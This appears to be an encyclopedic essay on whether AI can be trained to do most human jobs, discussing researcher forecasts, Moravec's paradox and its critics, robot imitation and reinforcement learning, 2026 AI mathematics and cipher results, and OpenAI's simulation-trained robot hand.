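# Can AI Be Trained to Do Most Human Jobs? Narrow Demos and General Competence

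## What it would mean for AI to do most jobs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now acquire most of their abilities through training. Engineers adjust the millions or billions of numbers in a program called a neural network until its outputs match examples or earn a high score. Researchers have long asked whether people could train such systems to do most human jobs, and by late 2026 the evidence was mixed. AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for generations, but robots still often failed at housework, especially in homes where nobody had trained them.

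AI researchers had expected something closer to the reverse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers forecast when AI would reach various milestones. Their pooled forecasts gave laundry folding at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and put the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in a later group. Wiring a house was also in the later group, so the forecasters did not think all manual work was easy. Hard reasoning tends to be easier for machines than simple physical tasks, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, so an AI's ability to prove a theorem is little evidence that it can do a day of cleaning.

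### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable end, such as clearing a table after lunch. A job is the changing set of tasks a worker is responsible for. A waiter clears tables, but also decides to wipe up a spill before collecting the plates, notices when a guest wants the bill, and takes responsibility for a broken glass.

Researchers mostly study tasks, because they can score them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and what people do in them, and collected over 60,000 gradings of AI output from experienced workers. The study is unusually broad, but it covers only tasks that a language model can do in text. Someone has also already divided the work into tasks and written each one down, whereas in most jobs dividing up the work is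 part of the job.

AI's ability to do jobs also doesn't determine by itself what happens to employment. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sets out three views: AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually, or creates new ones. The same level of ability could lead to any of these outcomes, depending on prices, law and taste. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which could be true even if AI can be trained to do most jobs.

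### Ways of stating the claim

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, gave the most direct version in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" that programs pass if they can perform the jobs people ordinarily perform. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal, which would measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so he plainly meant to count manual work.

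The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as harder than a robot earning a university degree by attending classes. It also lists a much smaller test, walking into an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee, which grew out of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2007 remark that nobody would ever build a robot able to do this. Making coffee is a single task, but it is difficult here because the house is unfamiliar.

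OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" makes this definition easier to meet than Nilsson's full test. The word "valuable" means that work is weighted by wages, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's.

Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another group about "full automation of labour", the point at which the same is true of every occupation. The pooled forecasts give a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and the second by 2116, and a 10% chance of the first by 2027 and the second by 2037.

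A gap of almost seventy years is odd because jobs consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which jobs they would still be unable to do two generations later. Yet Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and they write that they do not know the cause. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, offers the explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment could explain the gap only if some respondents ignored it.

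The order of the questions seems a more likely explanation. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about such an occupation will probably give a late date. Small changes in format do change these answers. Researchers put a 50% chance of machine intelligence 17 years away when asked for the year it would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when asked for its probability by given years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning the raw answers into one curve takes several judgement calls. The two dates are therefore weak forecasts, but they suggest that thinking about jobs makes experts consider obstacles that a list of tasks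 does not bring to mind.

They are also getting old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 round of the same survey under a title that ends "sooner than we thought". In April and May 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute answered a narrower question. The resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes mainly physical jobs such as cleaner and roofer's helper. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a midpoint estimate of 2050.

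Two other findings affect how much to trust such dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most, including those of AI experts, had predicted slower progress than occurred. Expectations also depend heavily on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the staff at Anthropic, an AI company, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff know the technology better, and presumably do more of their work on computers.

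### How much work is physical

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, which gives a rough measure of how much work could be done at a keyboard. They used O*NET job descriptions to rule out occupations that involve, for example, working outdoors every day or operating vehicles and machinery. The other 63% of jobs require the worker to be in a particular place, and that share is higher in poorer countries.

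A job can require someone to be present without being mostly manual. A security guard has to be there but lifts little, and a nurse's day includes a good deal of paperwork that software could take over. Still, the figure implies that an AI that did only the jobs people can do from home would fall well short of doing most jobs. Measured by pay, it would come close to half, because those jobs account for 46% of US wages on the same estimate. So a system with no body could nearly meet OpenAI's definition while failing Nilsson's test by a wide margin.

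### How a robot learns to clear a table

Suppose a robot with two arms and a few cameras is told to "clear the table". It has to put plates in a tub, cutlery in a tray and scraps in the bin. To make this possible, engineers train a policy, a function that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works on robot learning, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ consists of the camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints at time t. Aₜ is a short run of upcoming actions, and the policy gives the probability of each possible run given the observation.

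One way to train it is imitation learning. A person clears the table by controlling the arms remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's next action. Each recording is a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until its action on each recorded observation is close to the person's. A narrow skill can take few demonstrations. A method called ACT learned fine two-handed skills from 50. Broader abilities take many more, and Google trained RT-1, an early general policy, on about 130,000 recorded episodes from 13 robots.

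When a robot learns by imitation, small mistakes can lead to larger ones. If it grips a plate a centimetre off centre, the plate tilts, and the cameras record an image unlike any in the demonstrations, because the person never tilted a plate. The policy's next action is a little worse, which makes the next image even less like the demonstrations. Engineers call this compounding error. Predicting several actions at once reduces it, because the policy has fewer chances to drift.

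Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Engineers define a reward, such as one point for each item in the right place and a deduction for breakages. The robot then attempts the task, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The robot learns from its own mistakes, such as tilting a plate, and can in principle become better than its teachers. However, this takes a great many attempts, somebody has to lay the table again after each one, and the reward has to be something a machine can measure. Many engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator and then run it on a physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer.

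The two methods combine well. RECAP, a recent procedure that Kadam and Parsa describe, starts with demonstrations, then adds the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts who step in. A second network estimates how well an attempt is going, and the policy learns which actions turned out better than expected. Its developers tried it on robots that folded laundry, put boxes together and made espresso. In the hardest cases, the robots got through over twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often.

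Most current systems do not start from an empty network. A vision-language-action model begins as a network trained on images and text from the web, and engineers then train it further, or fine-tune it, to output robot actions. The hope is that it will already have some notion of a fork before it meets one. Whether that helps depends on what has changed since training, and good performance under changed conditions, which researchers call generalisation, comes in at least five sorts:

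- A new position: the plate lies further to the left than it ever did in the demonstrations.
- A new object: an enamel mug turns up where there had only been white china.
- A new room: another home, with its own table, lighting and clutter.
- A new task: the instruction is now to lay the table, and the robot has no examples of that.
- A new body: the policy has to run on a robot with different arms or hands.

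When a robot handles any of these without further training on the new object, room, task or body, researchers call the result zero-shot. The evidence does not show that a robot able to handle one of these changes can also handle those listed before it. In tests of π0.5, a model built to work in unfamiliar homes, its developers removed one kind of training data at a time. Recordings from other robots and other places mattered for performance in new homes, while web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from Google, transferred skills from two-armed robots to a humanoid, which is the last kind of change on the list. Yet Kadam and Parsa also review models with near-perfect benchmark scores that fail after small changes to the scene.

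### The argument in four premises

With this in place, the case for thinking that AI could be trained to do most jobs can be put as an argument:

1. A worker's skill is a mapping from what the worker senses and remembers to what the worker does next.
2. A large neural network can learn such a mapping.
3. People can supply enough examples, or enough practice, at a bearable cost.
4. What the network learns holds up, reliably, outside the conditions of training.

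Physical work requires the further premise that somebody can build a body good enough to carry out the actions. The dispute is mostly over the last two premises.

Describing skill as a mapping is close to a definition, so there is little in it to dispute. The difficulty is with the word "remembers". Most vision-language-action models act only on the present moment, according to Kadam and Parsa, because long histories take a lot of computation to process and because policies trained on them can latch onto cues unrelated to the right action. Running a dining room for a season requires far more memory than clearing a table, so a policy that clears tables well may lack something it would need to run the dining room.

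One argument that a network could learn the mapping comes from biology. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) treats the human brain as an existence proof for any cognitive task. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 30, so 30 years of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI training runs had passed that figure about two years before he wrote. He concludes that we already have enough computing power, and enough data for most tasks, but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He puts the size of such an algorithm at well under 100 megabytes, because the brain's version has to fit into the genome along with much else.

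Erdil then estimates the chance of finding it by 2030. Evolution's search can have used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations, and human researchers had used perhaps 10³⁰. If the answer is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude in between, and the researchers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the fifteen remaining orders of magnitude. That gives a 20% chance, which he halves to 10% for caution. The even spread is an assumption, so the estimate is tentative. His warning about extrapolation is more likely to hold up. A well-known 2016 table of what AI could and could not do included neither programming nor mathematics. Likewise, a robot's failure at some chore today is weak evidence that no robot will ever learn it.

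The existence proof is less reassuring about how hard it is to collect examples. People had already filled the internet with writing and code before anyone thought of training on it, but nobody had been recording the forces and joint movements of manual work. Kadam and Parsa estimate that π0, a predecessor of π0.5, used about 10,000 hours of robot data. GR00T N1.7, another recent model, used 20,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Erdil's billion seconds come to about 278,000 hours. The comparison is rough, since people sleep for a third of that time and spend little of the rest on tasks like clearing tables, but it casts doubt on the view that we already have the data needed for physical skills.

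Optimists reply that the supply of robot training data is growing and that adding more still helps. The LingBot-VLA paper reports that its robot model improved steadily as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Video of people at work is also far cheaper than teleoperation, which takes at least an hour of someone's labour for every hour recorded. However, video does not show what the fingers felt, which probably matters more for some tasks than others.

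Tasks and jobs differ most sharply in the reliability they require. Suppose a robot is clearing a table of twenty items and handles each one correctly 99% of the time. If the failures are independent and it cannot recover from them, the probability that it clears the whole table without a mistake is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per item, the probability drops to 36%. A waiter might clear fifty tables in a shift, so even the better robot would leave something dropped or misplaced at about nine of them, and a person would have to step in each time. A robot that can detect a dropped fork and pick it up can still do the job with a fairly high rate of slips. But skilled people rarely drop forks while recording demonstrations, so a policy trained only by imitation has few examples of picking them up to learn from.

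A public demo of a robot at work seldom helps settle either disputed premise. The video shows a task going well in a place the company chose. Viewers usually cannot tell how many hours of data went into training the robot, or how many runs failed before the one they are watching.

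## Moravec's paradox and its critics

In the 1970s Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, tried to make a mobile robot see. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls that the laboratory's computer needed hours to match the views from two eyes, although reasoning programs had already beaten people in some specialised areas. His best-known statement of this contrast is in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving and moving.

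*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes what happened when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, though a person had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable.

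Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, explained why this surprised people. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote: "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." We notice mental processes that work badly, such as long division, but not those that work smoothly, such as reaching for a cup. Minsky concluded that we cannot trust our offhand judgements about which abilities are simple. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, later remarked that early researchers had taken intelligence to be whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging. That included chess and calculus, but not telling a cup from a chair, which a four-year-old does easily.

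### Three claims under one name

People now use the name "Moravec's paradox" for three separate claims. One is that computers in the 1980s were better at reasoning than at seeing and moving. This is well supported if "reasoning" means solving small, well-defined problems. Moravec himself complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

Another explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection had time to organise large parts of the brain for those skills. Moravec thought that abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that people are still bad at it. If so, it should be easier to build a machine that reasons as well as people do than one that picks up blocks as well as they do.

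The most important claim for jobs is a rule for predicting which work machines will do next. Its popular form is that whatever people find hard is easy for AI, and whatever they find easy is hard for AI. Moravec's own version was more careful. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that is slowly flooding as computers improve. Arithmetic and rote memory are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills, partly because in 1996 a program called EQP had proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

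Moravec expected computers to match humans at even the tasks hardest for computers within about half a century. He thought the main obstacle was a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10 trillion operations per second by scaling up from the retina, the part of the nervous system that engineers could best compare with a vision program. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he later raised this estimate to 100 trillion, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

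Single chips of roughly that power now exist, though they cost far more than $1,000. The robots are further behind. In 1991 Moravec forecast that the robots of 2000 to 2010 would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. By 1998 he called household robots the one big exception to the success of his earlier near-term forecasts. The robots therefore probably lacked more than computing power, and later writers disagree about what else was missing.

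### Erdil's version

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, keeps the evolutionary explanation but argues that a skill's age is not enough to explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He wrote the essay while at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and warns that much of it is speculative.

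Erdil begins with how little information the genome can hold. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and storing each one's strength in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the gap is too large for this to affect the argument.) Storing the strengths would take over 100,000 times more space than the genome has, so people cannot inherit them. The genome can only hold a general layout, a method of learning and some basic instincts. In 1998 Moravec similarly noted that an insect's genome is big enough to specify the wiring of its hundred thousand neurons, while the human genome is too small to specify the wiring of a human brain.

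Evolution therefore improved the brain's design and its way of learning, rather than training the brain the way engineers train a network. Each person then has to learn from scratch.

Erdil estimates that this learning takes roughly 10²⁴ operations by age 30, the same figure he gives in his later essay. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, because synapses fire anywhere from 1 to 100 times a second. Since the largest AI systems already use that much computing, and far more data than a person ever sees, he infers that the brain has better learning methods for some skills. The brain's methods are not better for every skill, because many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

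Erdil uses two conditions to work out which skills have the best methods. First, the skill has to be old, because natural selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, antibiotic-resistant bacteria can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. General reasoning is too new to meet this condition. Second, being better at the skill has to have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Early communication fails this condition, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the others communicate badly. Seeing and moving meet both conditions.

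All this assumes that evolution had room to keep improving these skills. If it found the best possible design early, hundreds of millions of further years would have added nothing. Erdil thinks there was room because AI systems still perform poorly at some tasks, though he admits this is not decisive. This reasoning is also slightly circular, because that poor performance is what he is trying to explain.

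Nobody can directly measure how strongly natural selection has acted on a skill such as folding a shirt, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in the skill. Strong selection tends to leave everyone about equally good. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. We also tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best people outperform the typical person, so tasks that everyone does equally well look easy. Erdil's rule is that the larger the gap between the median person and the best people, given equal training, the sooner AI is likely to do the task.

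Erdil treats the gap in skill between people as one signal among many, and it has weaknesses. People may fold shirts about equally well because there is a limit to how well anyone can do it. Surgery leaves more room for excellence, and surgeons with similar training probably differ a good deal in skill. Judged by that gap alone, surgery might be automated early, but Erdil expects it to be automated late because it requires dexterity.

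His forecast also takes into account how much training data is available. He expected AI to do these kinds of work relatively early:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- writing novels, composing music and making digital art
- large parts of senior management that people can do remotely, although he thought humans would keep the posts for social and legal reasons

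He expected the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Teachers and pharmacists are not in this group because, although they usually work in person, they do not need complex perception or movement. If he is right, many of the 63% of US jobs that people cannot do from home may be easier to automate than one would expect from that figure.

### Narayanan's objections

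The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which he published no later than February 2026, he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two ratings against each other. The result depends on which tasks go into the sample, and there are four possible combinations:

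| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Measuring the brightness of an image; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered ancient scripts |

AI researchers mostly study tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Football is a good research problem because people show that it is possible, and web search is useful because people are so slow at it. Researchers no longer write papers about tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both people and machines, and few serious researchers spend their careers trying to predict hit songs, which is hard for both. A sample that leaves out these last two kinds of task will show Moravec's paradox whether or not it holds in general.

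This objection to the popular rule is good, but it does not show that a task's difficulty for people is useless for predicting its difficulty for AI. Erdil argues that brains and artificial networks work in fundamentally similar ways, so similar tasks should be hard for both, except where natural selection has given people an advantage. Narayanan thinks the paradox has no predictive power. Without the graph, it is hard to say which of them is closer to the truth.

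Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked only in closed domains, where someone had specified all the rules in advance. In open domains such as law, reasoning depends on common sense, which is supposed to be hard for AI. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without common sense.

He suggests that AI may instead be limited by a lack of verifiers, or quick and reliable ways to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and check who won each one, but a program that wrote millions of legal arguments would have no comparable way to check which were good.

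Narayanan's best counterexample is vision. Researchers used to cite it as a typical case of the paradox, but they stopped after object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind this improvement dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, and researchers only needed to run them on graphics chips. Narayanan concludes that the difficulty of robotics today does little to rule out a similarly sudden advance.

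Vision is also a problem for Erdil's argument. It is as old and as important for survival as almost any human skill, so by his two conditions it should have been harder to automate than mathematics. Yet he writes that in the 2010s programs matched people at picking out the cats in a photograph, well before AI could do research mathematics. He could reply that the web supplied a huge number of labelled pictures, since he allows that plentiful data can make up for worse learning methods. But that would mean the availability of data can matter more than evolutionary history.

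### Mathematics, ciphers and scripts in 2026

Erdil expected abstract mathematics to be among the first things AI could do, and events have proved him right. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second Millennium Prize problem ever solved.

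The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude had tried and failed to prove it by August, but had made progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

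Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof a day later. People still cannot read it in the ordinary way. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

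Narayanan's claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth is hard to maintain for pure mathematics after these results. They are weaker evidence against his claim that reasoning well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved", because mathematical proofs can be checked unusually well. The results also don't settle whether checking is the main limit on AI or whether evolutionarily new skills are the easiest to automate. Success would be expected either way, because mathematics is both evolutionarily new and easy to check.

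Old codes come closer to one of Narayanan's examples, since he listed undeciphered ancient scripts among the tasks that are hard for both people and AI. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that people using general-purpose AI models have solved dozens of historical ciphers. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, AI engineer Carter Church took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. He needed to know "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and he said AI mostly brings persistence. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data.

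A cipher differs from an undeciphered script because it usually disguises a message in a known language, such as French, by a rule. A codebreaker can tell when a guess at the rule is right, because a wrong guess almost always produces nonsense. A computer can therefore try many rules and see which one works. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier says that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. His example may be a poor one, since a reader soon posted a link to a refutation of the solution.

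Scholars may not know the language behind an undeciphered script, so they have no clear way to recognise a correct reading. The script of the Indus civilisation, which flourished over 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, is an extreme case. Its inscriptions are typically about five signs long, and no one has found a translation of any of them into a known language. Some researchers doubt that the signs represent a language at all.

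In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) explains his method. He assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. Claude then matched the signs to words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and judged that Old Tamil names fitted the seals best. Raj also tested scrambled seals as a control. But when the information architect Harsha Garlapati ran the same code with Japanese, an unrelated language, he could "read" a seal in that too, so there is little reason to trust the method's Tamil readings.

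Another claim concerns Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete. Scholars can guess the sounds of many of its signs because it shares 60 signs with Linear B, a later script they can read, but they do not know what the words mean. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reported in June that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, believed he had identified the language as an extinct relative of Hebrew. Experts at two universities were reviewing his work at the time. Neither claim is yet a good enough reason to drop Narayanan's example.

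The historian Benjamin Breen reached a similar view of where AI does well by trying it on problems in his own field. *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026) recommends choosing problems that experts have already identified and for which all the data is available digitally. Breen considers it most important that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Much manual work fails at least one of these conditions. For example, a plumber often has to find out what the problem is, and the relevant information may be behind a wall instead of in digital form.

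### The missing-data explanation

In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, attributes the paradox mainly to robots' lack of data, calling it "a statement about the challenges of data sparsity". Engineers cannot program a robot to wash a greasy pan because people do not consciously know how they do it, which is Minsky's point again. Nor can a robot learn the task from text, since people rarely write down how to move an arm, and a written description would not be enough anyway. Without instructions or examples, the robot will perform badly however simple the task seems.

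This explanation fits the history of computer vision well, because the web was full of pictures and captions. It also fits the company's own tests, in which its model averaged 52% success on a set of household challenges while a comparison model without robot pretraining never succeeded. That result shows that robot data helps a great deal, but not that data is all robots lack. The company also has an interest in believing that data is enough, because it builds its products on such data.

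Erdil could accept most of this. People may learn to use their hands from relatively little experience because evolution gave them good methods for learning this, whereas robots have worse methods and so need more examples. The two explanations predict different outcomes if robot data became plentiful.

The popular rule that tasks easy for people are hard for machines gives no reason to expect much change, since washing a pan would be just as easy for people as before. Moravec placed hand-eye coordination among the last skills to be automated, but he expected machines to master it by about 2048. He also noted that engineers can copy what one robot learns to every other robot, so they would need to collect the data only once. On Erdil's account, robots would improve, but manual skills would probably take more data than language did, and plumbers would still be harder to replace than programmers.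 Physical Intelligence expects each new task to need less data as its models learn more general skills. The hard part would then shift from controlling the hands to deciding what to do.

If verifiers matter as much as Narayanan suggests, more data would help most on tasks where a machine can easily check whether the robot has succeeded. A robot might then learn to sort parcels long before it learned to tidy a stranger's kitchen, because even people disagree about what counts as tidy. Narayanan himself does not offer a forecast.

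One way to compare these accounts is to measure how many hours of data a robot needs to learn a new manual skill reliably. If that number keeps falling towards what a person needs, the missing-data explanation will look stronger. If it stays far higher even for models trained on huge amounts of robot data, Erdil is probably right that the brain has a better way of learning. Simulators already allow a version of this test, because they provide large amounts of practice cheaply and can score each attempt. Handling objects and running are both very old skills, so if robots learn them well in simulation, a skill's evolutionary age is a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines to learn.

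## A cube-turning hand and running humanoids, both trained in simulation

In May 2017 OpenAI began trying to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube*, the hand could do it in a simulator by July 2017, but a year later the physical hand could still only turn a solid block. It did not solve a real cube until October 2019. Running has transferred from simulators to physical robots much more easily, and in August 2026 several humanoid robots ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has.

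### Turning a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the first stage of OpenAI's project. It used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. Tendons move the joints, much as in a human hand. Someone puts a block on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to a target orientation, after which it gets a new target. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends more than 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets in a row.

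The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. At each moment the reward was how far the block had turned towards its target. Reaching the target added 5, and dropping the block subtracted 20. All the training took place in a simulator because a physical hand breaks too often to supply the millions of samples needed.

The simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons, and it treated the fingertips as perfectly rigid, although real ones give a little. A policy trained in one such simulator can come to depend on its errors and then fail on the physical hand. The team's answer was domain randomisation, which means training the policy in a great many simulators that differ from each other at random. Let λ stand for the settings of one simulator, and P for the distribution from which the computer draws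 those settings. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, λ)], with λ drawn at random from P.

Here R(π, λ) is the total reward the policy earns in a simulator with settings λ, and E is the average over all the simulators. At the start of each attempt, the computer set friction to between 70% and 130% of its standard value, and masses to between 50% and 150%. It changed the block's size by up to 5%. It also delayed the hand's actions, added noise to the sensor readings and nudged the block with small random forces.

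The team hoped the real hand would behave like one of the simulated ones. But a policy that has to handle both slippery and sticky blocks might handle both badly unless it can detect which kind it is holding. The team therefore gave the network a memory, so it could adjust to what had happened earlier in the trial. After five seconds of simulated handling, they could predict from the network's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average with 80% accuracy. On the physical hand, the policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets in a row, compared with 3.5 for one without it.

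With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice instead of 3, although the computers completed this in around 50 hours. But a policy trained without randomisation reached a median of zero targets on the physical hand.

Even the best-trained policies did much worse on the physical hand than in simulation. The policy that reached a median of 13 targets on the physical hand had reached 50, the maximum, in simulation. Its ten physical trials ranged from 1 to 50. With an eight-sided prism, the median was only 5 after further training on that shape, and with a ball, the hand never managed more than a few turns in a row.

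### Turning a Rubik's Cube

Andrychowicz and colleagues had chosen the random ranges by hand, spending months adjusting them to suit one particular set-up. When the team reran the 2018 policy a year later, after upgrading the hand and the simulator, its median fell from 13 targets to 2.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, therefore let the computer choose the ranges, a method they called automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulator that matches measurements of the physical hand. The program then repeats three steps:

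1. It picks one setting, such as friction, fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range, and draws all the other settings at random.
2. It records how well the policy does under those conditions.
3. Once it has enough results, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it widens the range at that end. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.

The simulators therefore become more varied only as the policy learns to handle the variation. Policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly.

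The cube policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, using 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. A conventional program, Kociemba's solver, calculated which faces to turn, and the policy learned only to carry out the moves. It learned to turn the top face by a quarter and to flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The hand also had a lot of help with sensing. A motion-capture system tracked its fingertips, and three cameras tracked the cube's position. In most tests the cube contained sensors that reported over Bluetooth how far each face had turned. The team also tried using the cameras alone, but had to cut a corner off each centre sticker so the network could tell which way the face was pointing.

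They gave each policy ten trials on the physical hand. To save labour, they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it because the same moves work in reverse. The full sequence had 26 quarter turns, the most any cube can require, and 17 flips. They also counted how often the hand completed half of the sequence, which they treat as equal to solving a cube that needs 15 turns.

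| How the policy was trained | How it sensed the faces | Average moves completed | Success rate, 15 turns | Success rate, 26 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest variety | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
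| The same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

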